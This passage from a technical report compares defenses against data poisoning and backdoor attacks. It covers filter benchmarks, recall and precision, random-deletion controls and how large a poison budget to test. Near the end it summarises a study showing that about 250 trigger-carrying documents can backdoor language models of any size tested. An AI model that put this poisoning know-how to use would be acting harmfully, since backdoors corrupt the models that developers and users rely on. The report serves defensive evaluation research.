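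ABL shows the opposite pattern. Wu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against a clean-label backdoor and had it isolate 500 images. All 500 were clean at a poison rate of 5%, but all 500 were poisoned at 10%, because the gap in training loss between poisoned and clean images was larger.

At a 10% poisoning rate, a clean-label attack poisons all 5,000 images in its target class, the only class it can alter. A filter with perfect recall would have to delete the whole class. ABL's 500 suspects amount to a recall of 10%, and deleting them would leave 4,500 poisoned images in place. ABL can still work because it uses the suspects to train the backdoor out of the network.

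Defenses that retrain on clean images show another pattern, with ASR rising at first and then dropping sharply as the poison rate increases. Wu and colleagues conclude that a higher poison rate can make an attack easier to defeat because it makes the difference between poisoned and clean examples more visible. A filter may also recognize a larger group of poisons more easily, but missing a tenth of that group does more damage.

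Small differences between two entries on the leaderboard are weak evidence. Wu and colleagues repeated the 2022 runs several times and saw similar trends with some fluctuation. They also found that the choice of which images to poison clearly affected ASR at a 1% poisoning rate, while most selection methods gave similar results at 10%.

### OpenBackdoor and the perfect filter

In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) introduced OpenBackdoor, a toolkit with 12 attacks and five defenses for text classifiers. They objected that earlier papers mixed up three situations, in which an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset, a general-purpose language model with a backdoor, or a finished classifier with one. A filter helps only in the first, because in the other two the user never sees the poisoned data.

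For that situation, OpenBackdoor tested four triggers: rare words, a fixed sentence, a particular sentence structure and a particular writing style. It varied the poison rate from zero to 20% and used poisons with correct labels, false labels or a mixture. The attack success rate was already around 20% with no poisoning. The triggers themselves alter the text, and a review rewritten in another style may lose some of its meaning, so OpenBackdoor also measures how much each trigger disturbs fluency, grammar and meaning.

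Cui and colleagues found few defenses for cleaning a text dataset, so they wrote a filter called CUBE as a baseline. It works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the poisoned data and record the features it assigns to each text.
2. Compress the features to ten dimensions and group the texts with a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions.
3. Keep only the largest cluster for each label and delete everything else.

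CUBE resembles activation clustering, but it doesn't force each class into exactly two clusters. Cui and colleagues compared it with BKI, ONION, STRIP and RAP at a poison rate of 10% on SST-2, a set of 6,920 training sentences from film reviews. BKI searches the training data for trigger words. The other three normally inspect inputs to a finished model, and Cui and colleagues adapted them to training data. The table gives ASR in percent for each trigger. The last column gives the accuracy after a run with no attack, which shows how much each filter lowers accuracy on clean data.

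| Filter | Rare words | Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | Writing style | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 86 | 77 | 91.1 |
| ONION | 30 | 50 | 89 | 83 | 91.7 |
| BKI | 16 | 34 | 88 | 82 | 91.2 |
| STRIP | 100 | 29 | 89 | 83 | 87.8 |
| RAP | 91 | 27 | 93 | 85 | 91.9 |
| CUBE | 16 | 24 | 46 | 22 | 90.7 |
| Perfect filter | 12 | 15 | 32 | 29 | – |

This table is better than most because its bottom row gives a target for the other rows. Cui and colleagues deleted exactly the poisoned texts and retrained, and ASR was still between 12% and 32%.

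Only CUBE reduced ASR on the last two triggers. The other filters look for suspicious words, and a sentence-structure trigger contains none. On rare words, BKI did as well as CUBE. CUBE beat the perfect filter by seven points on writing style, most likely through luck in training. Similar gaps elsewhere in the table, such as the five points between CUBE and STRIP on the fixed sentence, are therefore hard to interpret.

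### APBench, where filters have little to delete

*APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tests nine availability attacks on image classifiers against eight defenses and four kinds of augmentation. In this literature the "attacker" is often someone protecting their own photographs. They add faint changes to every picture before posting it, so that companies that scrape the pictures can't train a good model on them. The network learns the added pattern as a shortcut instead of learning to recognize the object, so it fails on ordinary images.

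The score is therefore accuracy on clean test images, and a good defense raises it. The table gives this accuracy in percent for six of the attacks on CIFAR-10, with every training image altered. Normal training on clean data reaches 94%. UEraser-Max trains on the hardest of several strongly altered copies of each image. AVATAR, like Hong and colleagues' defense, denoises the images with a diffusion model. Adversarial training adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the images during training.

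| Attack | No defense | Grayscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | AVATAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 21 | 92 | 81 | 94 | 76 | 83 |
| Hypocritical | 70 | 63 | 85 | 88 | 86 | 81 |
| Targeted adversarial | 6 | 11 | 84 | 79 | 88 | 80 |
| Linear-separable | 13 | 65 | 80 | 93 | 77 | 81 |
| Autoregressive | 12 | 35 | 85 | 90 | 89 | 81 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 15 | 20 | 78 | 78 | 66 | 15 |

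UEraser-Max had the best result against seven of the nine attacks. AVATAR did best against targeted adversarial poisoning, and JPEG compression narrowly led against the one-pixel shortcut. Converting images to grayscale removed nearly all of the error-minimizing attack's effect but did almost nothing against two others. JPEG compression beat adversarial training, which takes far more computing, on six of the nine. Training length differed between defenses, so part of a defense's lead may come from longer training. UEraser-Max had 300 passes through the data and JPEG had 200, while the paper gives both 50 and 200 for ordinary training on CIFAR-10.

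None of these defenses deletes examples, because the default setting poisons every image. A filter with perfect recall would return an empty dataset. Any filter would have 100% precision whatever it removed, and its false positive rate would be undefined because there are no clean images.

Poisoning only part of the data doesn't help filters much either, because the attacks then weaken by themselves. Qin and colleagues tried poisoning rates from 20% to 80% and found that low rates mostly nullified the attacks. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) reports accuracy under three other attacks on CIFAR-10, which was between 76% and 84% with 95% of the images poisoned and between 88% and 91% with 80% poisoned. At the 80% rate, a perfect filter would leave 10,000 images, and a model trained on those might do no better than one trained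 on the full poisoned set.

*Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) challenges the belief that 20% clean data is enough to defeat an availability attack, and presents an attack designed to work despite that much clean data. Filtering would matter against such an attack, but APBench includes neither the attack nor a filter to test on it.

### Choosing among the suites

In federated learning, many devices train copies of a model on their own data and send only the updates to a central server, so the server can't run the filters described in this report on the training examples. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) introduces an open-source suite of more than 32 attacks and defenses for this setting, and tests poisoned data together with tampered updates.

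Yu and colleagues (2024) criticize most backdoor suites for covering only one type of data. Large language models have separate suites, such as BackdoorLLM and *PoisonBench* (2025). The table compares the suites discussed in this section.

| Suite | Data | Attacks | Filters | Held fixed | Varied | Latest sign of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | Small images | Backdoor | Spectral signatures, activation clustering and five newer detectors | Basic training recipe | Poison rate, network, dataset | Promise of new methods, late 2025 |
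| OpenBackdoor | Text | Backdoor | CUBE, BKI and three adapted defenses | Network and 10% poison rate in filter tests | Trigger, dataset | Code change, April 2023 |
| APBench | Images | Availability | None | Network and ε in the main tests | Share poisoned, network, dataset, ε | Journal version, 2024 |
| Federated-learning suite | Data spread over devices | Poisoned data and tampered updates | Not applicable | Shared codebase | Learning algorithm, differences between devices | Release, 2025 |

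Only BackdoorBench shows clear signs of continuing work. The April 2023 date for OpenBackdoor comes from the software index Ecosyste.ms, which last checked the code a month later, so prospective users would need to check the repository for its current state. Qin and colleagues published APBench in a journal in 2024.

### What the suites leave out

None of the three main suites includes removal counts in its headline results. BackdoorBench computes all five of its measures from the finished network, and the count of 500 suspects for ABL is a rare exception. Cui and colleagues suggest measuring how well a filter detects poisons, but they report only ASR and accuracy in their main comparison. Researchers can use BackdoorBench's published datasets to count the poisons that a filter caught.

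The suites also lack an attacker who knows which filter the defender will use and designs the poisons to evade it. BackdoorBench comes closest, since its journal version lists Adap-Blend and BELT, two attacks designed to get past existing kinds of defense. However, neither was among the 16 attacks listed on its project page in late 2025. Even with them, the suite would test fixed attacks rather than one tuned to the filter under test.

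The suites do little testing at large scale. BackdoorBench's largest regular dataset is Tiny ImageNet, with 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels, and its project page still lists the same four datasets as in 2022. The 2022 supplement includes a test on the full-sized ImageNet, but outside the regular grid. OpenBackdoor's largest training set has 108,000 news texts, and APBench's only full-sized pictures are 20,000 training images from ImageNet. Developers who train on millions of scraped examples therefore have to extrapolate from these results. The drop in scores that Wu and colleagues saw on Tiny ImageNet suggests that results on small images may overstate how well a defense works.

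## Counting what a filter removes and what it costs in accuracy

Two filters can have similar attack success rates and clean accuracy even if one deletes much more data than the other. Benchmark suites rarely count how many examples each filter deletes, so most of the evidence comes from papers that introduce a new filter and compare it with older ones.

### Recall, precision and the false positive rate

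Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and a filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The filter deletes 475 of the poisoned images, leaving 25, and also deletes 2,475 of the 49,500 clean images. Its precision, the share of deleted images that are poisoned, is therefore 475 out of 2,950, or about 16%.

Precision is low here because poisons are rare. For a recall r, a false positive rate f and a poison rate p,

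precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

At a poison rate of 10%, the same filter would have a precision of 68%, even though it would be no better at telling poisons from clean images. Precision figures from tests at different poison rates are therefore not comparable. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran their main tests at a 10% poison rate but reported recall and the false positive rate, whose definitions do not depend on the poison rate.

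People checking images by hand do much worse than the filter in this example. Zeng and colleagues hired annotators, who wrongly flagged about 9% of the clean images and caught fewer than 14% of the poisoned images that had altered pixels and correct labels. At a 1% poison rate, annotators with those error rates would remove about 4,500 clean images and at most 70 poisoned ones, a precision below 2%.

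The names of these measures vary between papers. Hou and colleagues call recall the true positive rate, while Zeng and colleagues report the false negative rate, the share of poisons the filter misses. Zeng and colleagues also use "precision" for the share of kept images that are clean. Meta-Sift's precision of 100% in their tests means the small subset it kept had no poison, but it doesn't show how many poisons Meta-Sift would find in the rest of the dataset.

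Han and colleagues use "false-positive rate" for the share of deleted images that were clean, which is one minus precision. In one of their tests, SAGE, the filter they propose, deleted 897 images, of which 480 were poisoned and 417 were clean. Their definition gives a rate of 46%. The usual definition, the share of clean images that were deleted, gives 0.8%, because there were 49,500 clean images in total.

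### What a lower attack success rate costs

Many papers don't report how much a defense reduces accuracy. Abad and colleagues found in their review that papers reported the attack success rate for about 65% of backdoor defenses at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences, but clean accuracy for only 48% and 39%.

In 2022, Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with older filters and reported both what each filter removed and how much it reduced accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each of 100 datasets poisoned by gradient matching, with 500 poisons per dataset and an ε of 8. The results below are for 200 passes through the data, since the attack was weaker in their shorter runs of 40.

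At each filtering step, EPIC chooses a number of central images in each class, assigns every other image to the nearest one by gradient, and deletes the central images that have no others assigned to them. It was run at strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which give the number of central images as a share of the dataset. A higher strength leaves more images isolated, so EPIC deletes more. The table also gives the number of mistakes that each accuracy implies on 10,000 test images.

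| Filter | ASR | Clean accuracy | Test images misclassified | Training time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 94.95% | 505 | 1:18 |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 92.99% | 701 | 3:22 |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.88% | 912 | 2:33 |
| EPIC, strength 0.1 | 2.3% | 92.50% | 750 | 1:50 |
| EPIC, strength 0.2 | 1.0% | 89.71% | 1,029 | 1:35 |
| EPIC, strength 0.3 | 0.7% | 87.05% | 1,295 | 1:28 |

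Spectral signatures did better than activation clustering here, with about the same ASR and two more points of accuracy. EPIC at its weakest setting lowered ASR by a further 7.7 points and accuracy by half a point, a tradeoff most developers would probably accept.

The stronger settings are harder to justify. Going from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and ASR by 1.6 points. ASR had little room to fall, because a classifier's own errors would produce an ASR of 0.8% at the accuracy of the weakest setting and 1.4% at that of the strongest. EPIC at 0.3 reached the ASR expected of an unpoisoned model.

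A loss of 2.45 points in accuracy means 245 more mistakes per 10,000 images, an increase of about half over using no filter. A targeted attack changes the answer on a single image, so whether the filter is worth using depends on how much harm that one mistake could do compared with the many ordinary ones.

Filtering also takes time. Yang and colleagues write that EPIC needs "nearly no extra time", but at its weakest setting it lengthened training by 41%. The stronger settings took less time because they left fewer images to train on.

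Differentially private training, a defense that isn't a filter, did much worse on accuracy in the same test. It adds noise to the gradients so that no single example can have much influence on the model. It cut ASR to 2%, but accuracy fell to 80.71%.

### The SAGE comparison

Yang and colleagues' table doesn't include the number of images deleted. Han and colleagues reported that number in 2026, along with attack success rate and accuracy. They ran the tests themselves, and they had proposed one of the filters compared.

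Their filter, SAGE, relies on a small verified set of images that an expert has checked. On CIFAR-10, the set has two clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons, 22 images in all. A network trained on CIFAR-100 turns every image into features, and SAGE compares each unchecked image x with every verified image j:

score(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, j)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, j))

Here sim is the cosine similarity of the two images' features, and gⱼ is 1 if the verified image is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The scale τ, which the network learns in training, sets how strongly the weighting favors the closest matches. The score is the weighted share of poisons among the verified images, and SAGE deletes x if it is 0.5 or more.

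SAGE is the only filter in the comparison that starts with confirmed poisons. In a targeted attack all the poisons carry the label that the attacker wants, so two of them also reveal which class to search. This extra information may explain part of SAGE's lead. When Han and colleagues picked the clean images at random, SAGE deleted about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with about 180 to 220 when they picked two per class. The lower range doesn't match their own removal counts, which put clean deletions at about 350 to 500 for the same three attacks.

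The first table covers targeted attacks. Each cell gives ASR, then clean accuracy, in percent. On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned 500 images, and each ASR comes from 20 trials. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope attacked transfer learning, while gradient matching attacked a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The last row is for a VGG-16 trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet with 250 poisons.

| Attack and ε | No filter | SAGE | Deep k-NN | Meta-Sift | EPIC | Confusion Training |
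|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 8 | 15 / 94.6 | 0 / 92.6 | 0 / 93.9 | 15 / 92.3 | 0 / 94.7 | 5 / 94.7 |
| Feature collision, 16 | 25 / 94.6 | 0 / 93.9 | 10 / 94.3 | 25 / 92.6 | 0 / 94.7 | 5 / 94.5 |
| Feature collision, 22 | 35 / 94.6 | 0 / 94.3 | 10 / 94.8 | 35 / 92.6 | 0 / 94.7 | 20 / 94.2 |
| Bullseye Polytope, 8 | 100 / 94.6 | 0 / 93.7 | 20 / 94.7 | 25 / 91.6 | 10 / 94.7 | 45 / 94.2 |
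| Bullseye Polytope, 16 | 100 / 94.6 | 0 / 93.8 | 0 / 93.9 | 35 / 92.4 | 15 / 94.6 | 70 / 93.3 |
| Bullseye Polytope, 22 | 95 / 94.6 | 0 / 94.3 | 10 / 94.8 | 40 / 92.6 | 0 / 94.7 | 25 / 95.0 |
| Gradient matching, 8 | 75 / 94.9 | 0–5 / 89.8 | 10 / 89.7 | 20 / 89.1 | 10 / 87.9 | 10 / 90.4 |
| Gradient matching, 16 | 95 / 94.9 | 5 / 89.9 | 10 / 90.1 | 40 / 89.5 | 5 / 87.9 | 15 / 90.5 |
| Gradient matching, 22 | 100 / 94.9 | 0–5 / 90.3 | 5 / 89.9 | 60 / 88.4 | 5 / 88.1 | 15 / 91.2 |
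| Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope, 8 | 30 / 61.5 | 10 / 61.7 | 20 / 55.8 | 50 / 58.7 | 30 / 55.7 | 25 / 60.3 |

SAGE had the lowest ASR in every row, sometimes tied with another filter. Several of its leads are small. Without a filter, feature collision succeeded in only three to seven of 20 trials, and a 5-point gap is one trial. Meta-Sift did not reduce the success rate of feature collision at any ε, and on Tiny ImageNet the attack succeeded more often with it than without it. Confusion Training, a backdoor detector, performed poorly against Bullseye Polytope, an attack that has no trigger.

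The next table gives the number of poisons deleted and then the total number of images deleted on CIFAR-10, averaged over 20 runs. The last column gives the number of poisons that deleting as many images as EPIC did, but choosing them at random, would remove on average.

| Attack and ε | SAGE | Deep k-NN | Meta-Sift | EPIC | Random, same size as EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, 8 | 490 / 995 | 34 / 221 | 37 / 1,000 | 388 / 9,192 | 92 |
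| Feature collision, 16 | 497 / 769 | 85 / 273 | 42 / 1,000 | 454 / 9,190 | 92 |
| Feature collision, 22 | 496 / 831 | 115 / 303 | 30 / 1,000 | 374 / 9,196 | 92 |
| Bullseye Polytope, 8 | 500 / 847 | 65 / 252 | 70 / 1,000 | 448 / 9,243 | 92 |
| Bullseye Polytope, 16 | 496 / 832 | 176 / 363 | 84 / 1,000 | 481 / 9,237 | 92 |
| Bullseye Polytope, 22 | 500 / 858 | 219 / 406 | 105 / 1,000 | 427 / 9,290 | 93 |
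| Gradient matching, 8 | 482 / 844 | 19 / 205 | 24 / 1,000 | 58 / 19,405 | 194 |
| Gradient matching, 16 | 480 / 897 | 39 / 225 | 51 / 1,000 | 60 / 20,174 | 202 |
| Gradient matching, 22 | 496 / 827 | 56 / 242 | 59 / 1,000 | 57 / 20,002 | 200 |

Against gradient matching at an ε of 16, SAGE and EPIC both reached an ASR of 5%. SAGE deleted about 897 images and EPIC about 20,174, or 40% of the dataset. Despite deleting far more images, EPIC produced a classifier only two points less accurate than SAGE's. In transfer learning, EPIC's deletions did not reduce accuracy, probably because most of the learning had happened before the network was frozen.

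Meta-Sift always deletes 1,000 images in these tests because Han and colleagues set that quota. Papers differ on how well Meta-Sift works, partly because they set it up differently.

The third table covers four clean-label backdoors, each with 500 poisons in a single class. Narcissus uses a trigger that the attacker optimizes on public images. The three Wicked attacks use older triggers, but the attacker selects the images that are most useful to poison. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by first rescaling the features of each class so that unusual directions stand out more. Each cell again gives ASR and then clean accuracy, both in percent.

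| Attack | No filter | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | Confusion Training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 / 95.2 | 13.1 / 92.8 | 4.3 / 90.2 | 12.4 / 90.5 | 9.9 / 91.5 | 4.5 / 53.6 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 / 94.7 | 27.2 / 94.9 | 89.2 / 94.7 | 89.6 / 94.3 | 80.7 / 94.8 | 7.0 / 55.1 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 / 94.7 | 46.2 / 94.7 | 93.8 / 94.5 | 56.1 / 94.3 | 56.8 / 94.1 | 10.2 / 45.9 |
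| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 / 94.5 | 34.0 / 94.0 | 93.8 / 94.1 | 76.1 / 94.0 | 76.1 / 94.5 | 7.2 / 49.4 |

SAGE did best on the Wicked attacks among the filters that kept the classifier usable, but the ASR was still between 27% and 46%. Activation clustering had the lowest ASR of any filter on Narcissus but had no effect on the other three attacks.

FLARE's low ASR came with an accuracy of only 46% to 55%. The filter, by Hou and colleagues, collects unusually large or small activations from every layer of a network, splits the whole dataset into two clusters and deletes the more stable one. If the split separates some classes from others instead of poisons from clean images, the filter can delete whole classes, and a classifier trained without half of the classes cannot do much better than 50%. Han and colleagues attribute FLARE's low accuracy to the amount of data it discards, but they give no removal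 counts for the backdoor tests.

At these accuracies, the classifier's errors alone would produce an ASR of 5% to 6%, which is most of what remained after FLARE. BackdoorBench's defense effectiveness rate, which averages security and accuracy, would still be higher for FLARE on Wicked-SIG, at 0.71 against 0.59 for Confusion Training.

### Why a low recall can be enough

EPIC removed fewer poisons than random deletion would have in the gradient-matching tests. At an ε of 16, it deleted about 60 of the 500 poisons, while deleting the same number of examples at random would have removed about 202. Its recall was 12% against SAGE's 96%, yet the attack success rate fell from 95% to 5% with either filter.

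Effective poisons are the ones an attack needs to succeed. To find them, Yang and colleagues trained on different combinations of 500 poisons and looked for the smallest subset that made the attack work. About 8% of gradient-matching poisons (40 of 500) were effective in from-scratch training, compared with about 90% of Bullseye Polytope poisons in transfer learning.

A proposed explanation for the gap is that poisoning is harder when a model is trained from scratch. The poison then has to imitate the gradient of the whole network, which has a huge number of dimensions, and few images can do that under a tight perturbation bound. In transfer learning, it only has to imitate the much smaller gradient of the final layer.

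The theory also accounts for EPIC's worse-than-chance recall. Yang and colleagues argue that each effective poison follows its own path from its original class toward the target and ends up far from other images, while ineffective poisons become more alike and form larger groups. EPIC deletes isolated images, so it should catch the 40 effective poisons and spare the other 460. Deleting 60 poisons could therefore be enough to stop the attack. But Han and colleagues did not check which of those 60 were effective, so their counts are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

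A filter can stop an attack that needs nearly all of its poisons by removing a modest share of them. Against Bullseye Polytope at an ε of 16, Deep k-NN deleted 176 of the 500 poisons, a recall of 35%, and the attack failed in all 20 trials. Meta-Sift's recall was only 17%, but the attack success rate still fell from 100% to 35%.

High recall doesn't guarantee a successful defense either. In the same test, EPIC deleted 481 of the 500 poisons on average, but the attack still worked in three of 20 trials. The standard deviation was 69, so a few runs must have missed far more than the average of 19 poisons. Those may be the three in which the attack worked. Reporting recall separately for successful and failed attacks would show whether they were.

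A better measure would be recall among the effective poisons. Yang and colleagues plotted this recall against the share of all images deleted, and compared EPIC with two simpler rules: deleting the images with the highest training loss, or those the model was least confident about. The simpler rules deleted more clean images and missed many of the effective poisons. Identifying the effective poisons takes many training runs, so most comparisons will have to rely on ordinary recall and ASR together.

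### Accuracy losses that the deletions don't explain

In the gradient-matching tests, Deep k-NN deleted between 205 and 242 images, less than 0.5% of the dataset, and accuracy fell by about 5 points. EPIC deleted more than 80 times as many images, and accuracy fell by about 7 points. Accuracy fell by between 3.7 and 7 points with every filter in those three rows, even those that deleted few images.

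Han and colleagues report the losses but don't explain them. Two other results suggest that the deletions weren't the cause. In Yang and colleagues' shorter runs, Deep k-NN lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points against the same attack. In Han and colleagues' own Wicked backdoor tests, which also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, SAGE and activation clustering each lowered accuracy by at most half a point.

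The Tiny ImageNet results have the same problem. SAGE deleted 187 of the 100,000 images, and accuracy rose slightly. Deep k-NN deleted 220, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points, almost exactly as much as it did with EPIC, which deleted 40,036. The 33 additional images that Deep k-NN deleted cannot account for the difference in accuracy between it and SAGE.

The defended and undefended runs most likely differ in something besides the filter, such as the learning-rate schedule or data augmentation. For the backdoor tests, Han and colleagues describe a single training recipe and say they held it constant. They describe the gradient-matching runs more briefly and mention neither augmentation nor a schedule.

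A change in training that lowers accuracy by 5 points may also weaken the attack, which would lower the attack success rate (ASR). In Han and colleagues' runs at an ε of 8, Deep k-NN deleted 19 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, and ASR fell from 75% to 10%. In Yang and colleagues' runs, the same filter lowered ASR by only four points. Some of the drop that Han and colleagues credit to each filter could therefore come from the change in training.

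An experimenter can check whether the filtering pipeline itself lowers accuracy by running the poisoned data through it with the filter set to delete nothing. The result should match the undefended baseline. If accuracy is near 90% instead of 95%, the pipeline caused the difference.

### Random deletion as a control

Deleting data can affect a model even if the filter picks out poisoned images no better than chance. To separate the effect of deleting data from the effect of detecting poison, the experimenter deletes the same number of images at random, retrains, and compares recall, accuracy and ASR with the filter's. Deleting n images at random from a dataset of N images, P of them poisoned, removes nP/N poisoned images on average.

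Geiping and colleagues included this control in 2020 when they tested a filter that deletes outliers against their gradient-matching attack. The attack poisoned 4% of CIFAR-10, or 2,000 images, with an ε of 16. The results are averages over six runs.

| Deletions | Poisons, outlier filter | Clean images, outlier filter | Poisons, random | Clean images, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 252 | 200 | 300 |
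| 20% | 467 | 533 | 400 | 600 |

The totals of 500 and 1,000 imply that the deletions came from a single class of 5,000 images, of which 40% were poisoned. The filter's precision was nearly 50%, but choosing images from that class at random would give 40%, so the filter had learned very little. The control should therefore delete as many images from each class as the filter did. Otherwise, a filter that only picks the right class will seem to recognize poisoned images.

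Zeng and colleagues applied the same check to methods that select images to keep instead of images to delete. Each method picked the 100 images that looked cleanest in each CIFAR-10 class, and its score was the percentage of clean images among its picks from the attacked class. Against Narcissus, random selection scored 90%. A method that compared images with a typical example of the class, reconstructed from the trained network, scored 0%, meaning that all 100 picks were poisoned. A rule based on training loss scored 82% against Narcissus and 92% against feature collision, where random selection scored 90%.

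Random deletion can also show how fragile an attack is. Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of an ImageNet training set, poisons included, and their gradient matching attack still succeeded in all five runs. With 70% removed, it succeeded in three of five. EPIC's 5% ASR on CIFAR-10 is therefore unlikely to come from the size of its deletions alone.

The same test raises doubt about whether the attack depends on a small fixed subset of effective poisons, since deleting half of that subset at random should often have broken the attack. The attack may have survived because the clean images were also halved, leaving the poisons as the same share of the data. The experiment also used a different dataset from Yang and colleagues' and only five runs.

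Yang and colleagues found that the images EPIC keeps produce a gradient closer to that of the full dataset than a random subset of the same size does, which suggests that EPIC's deletions should disturb training less than random ones. But they didn't report the accuracy or ASR of a classifier trained on the random subsets. Han and colleagues' tables have no random-deletion row either, so it isn't clear how much of EPIC's 7-point loss in accuracy comes simply from training on 30,000 images instead of 50,000.

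### Running the filter on clean data

A developer who filters every dataset as a precaution will mostly be filtering clean ones. To measure the effect on accuracy in that case, an experimenter does a no-attack run, which means applying the filter to unpoisoned data, training a model on what is left, and comparing its accuracy with that of a model trained on the full dataset. Every deletion in this run is a false positive, and recall is undefined because there are no poisons to find.

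Abad and colleagues recommend that all papers discuss what happens without an attack, which most of the papers they reviewed don't do. Their 2025 experiments included a poison rate of zero. The table gives accuracy in those runs for two filters and for the unlearning method ABL. Each figure averages results from up to four networks, and the figures with no defense average all four.

| Defense | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
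|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 0.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 70.9% |
| ABL | 79.9% | 69.7% |

Spectral signatures lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 by about 11 points and ruined the classifier on ImageNet. Meta-Sift caused no loss on ImageNet, but its accuracy collapsed on CIFAR-100. ABL didn't lower accuracy on either clean dataset, but on ImageNet its accuracy dropped to 0.2% or less when the data contained any poison. Defenses that do well without an attack therefore still need to be tested for accuracy under attack. Abad and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, so tuning might have avoided some of the losses. Some runs also failed, so the averages for different defenses don't always cover the same networks, and differences of a few points are unreliable.

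The no-attack run also gives a baseline for ASR. On CIFAR-100, the trigger produced the attacker's label on less than 1% of images when there was no backdoor to activate. On ImageNet, however, a repair method called NAD had an ASR of 50% with no poison in the data. Its accuracy was 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. The network had probably collapsed into giving one answer for every image, which makes ASR 100% if that answer is the attacker's class and 0% otherwise.

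How much a filter deletes from clean data depends on its design. Filters with a removal quota always fill it, so the version of Meta-Sift that Han and colleagues tested would delete 1,000 clean images from an unpoisoned CIFAR-10. SAGE would delete nothing if the expert found no poisons, since every gⱼ in its formula would be zero. Han and colleagues didn't test this case, or the riskier one in which the expert marks a clean image as poisoned and SAGE then deletes the clean images that resemble it.

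## Choosing how much poison to test

An experimenter can state the attacker's budget as a share of the training set, a number of examples, or the perturbation bound ε. Most papers report the share first, but the same number of examples is a smaller share of a larger dataset. Five hundred poisoned images make up 1% of CIFAR-10 and about 0.05% of a dataset with a million images. A filter that does well in a test at 1% may never be used on data with that much poison.

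For clean-label attacks, the size of a single class also limits how much of the training data can be poisoned. When Abad and colleagues tried the clean-label backdoor Narcissus on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, even poisoning a whole class gave a lower poisoning rate than they used for other attacks. With no defense, the backdoor worked on less than 2% of triggered images, which left almost no successful attacks for a filter to prevent.

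### The same share in datasets of different sizes

If the poisoned share were a sufficient measure, an attack that poisons 1% of the data should work about equally well on small and large datasets. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this in 2021 on subsets of CIFAR-10, ranging from 500 images with five poisons to 50,000 images with 500 poisons. They kept each attack in its original setup. The table gives the attack success rate in percent for six of their nine dataset sizes.

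| Training images | Poisons | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46 | 100 | 6 | 26 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 67 | 98 | 2 | 43 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63 | 88 | 10 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72 | 82 | 4 | 55 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 72 | 55 | 30 | 59 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78 | 26 | 92 | 53 |

Success rates change differently for each attack. Convex polytope's fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor barely worked until it had several hundred poisons and then reached 92%. An experimenter comparing the two at "1% poisoned" would rank convex polytope higher on 10,000 images and the backdoor higher on 50,000. Standard errors are at most about 7 points, far too small to explain these changes.

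The number of poisons doesn't explain the results in the table either, since the convex polytope attack got weaker even though that number grew a hundredfold from the first row to the last. One possible reason is that clean images resembling the target pull the decision boundary back toward its proper place, and a larger dataset has more of them. This would affect a backdoor less, because no clean image contains the trigger.

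Schwarzschild and colleagues also raised the number of poisons while keeping the dataset at the benchmark's 2,500 images. The two backdoors never passed a 10% success rate, but in the white-box test feature collision rose from 22% with 25 poisons to 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. The researchers describe the gains as almost always small, which is true of the backdoors but not of feature collision in that test. With 250 poisons, every image in the attacked class was poisoned, so a perfect filter would have had to delete the whole class.

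### A near-constant number of documents

The strongest evidence for counting poisons comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight setups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 72 models.

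Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. When perplexity rose by 50, the text had visibly broken down.

Poisoning with 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, and this more than twentyfold difference had no clear effect on the outcome. A filter evaluation that fixed the rate at 0.0035% would have put over 5,000 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, far more than an attacker needs.

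The smaller models gave similar results when trained on half and on double the data, so dilution by clean text had little effect even when model size stayed the same. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have offset the dilution in comparisons where model size grew with the data.

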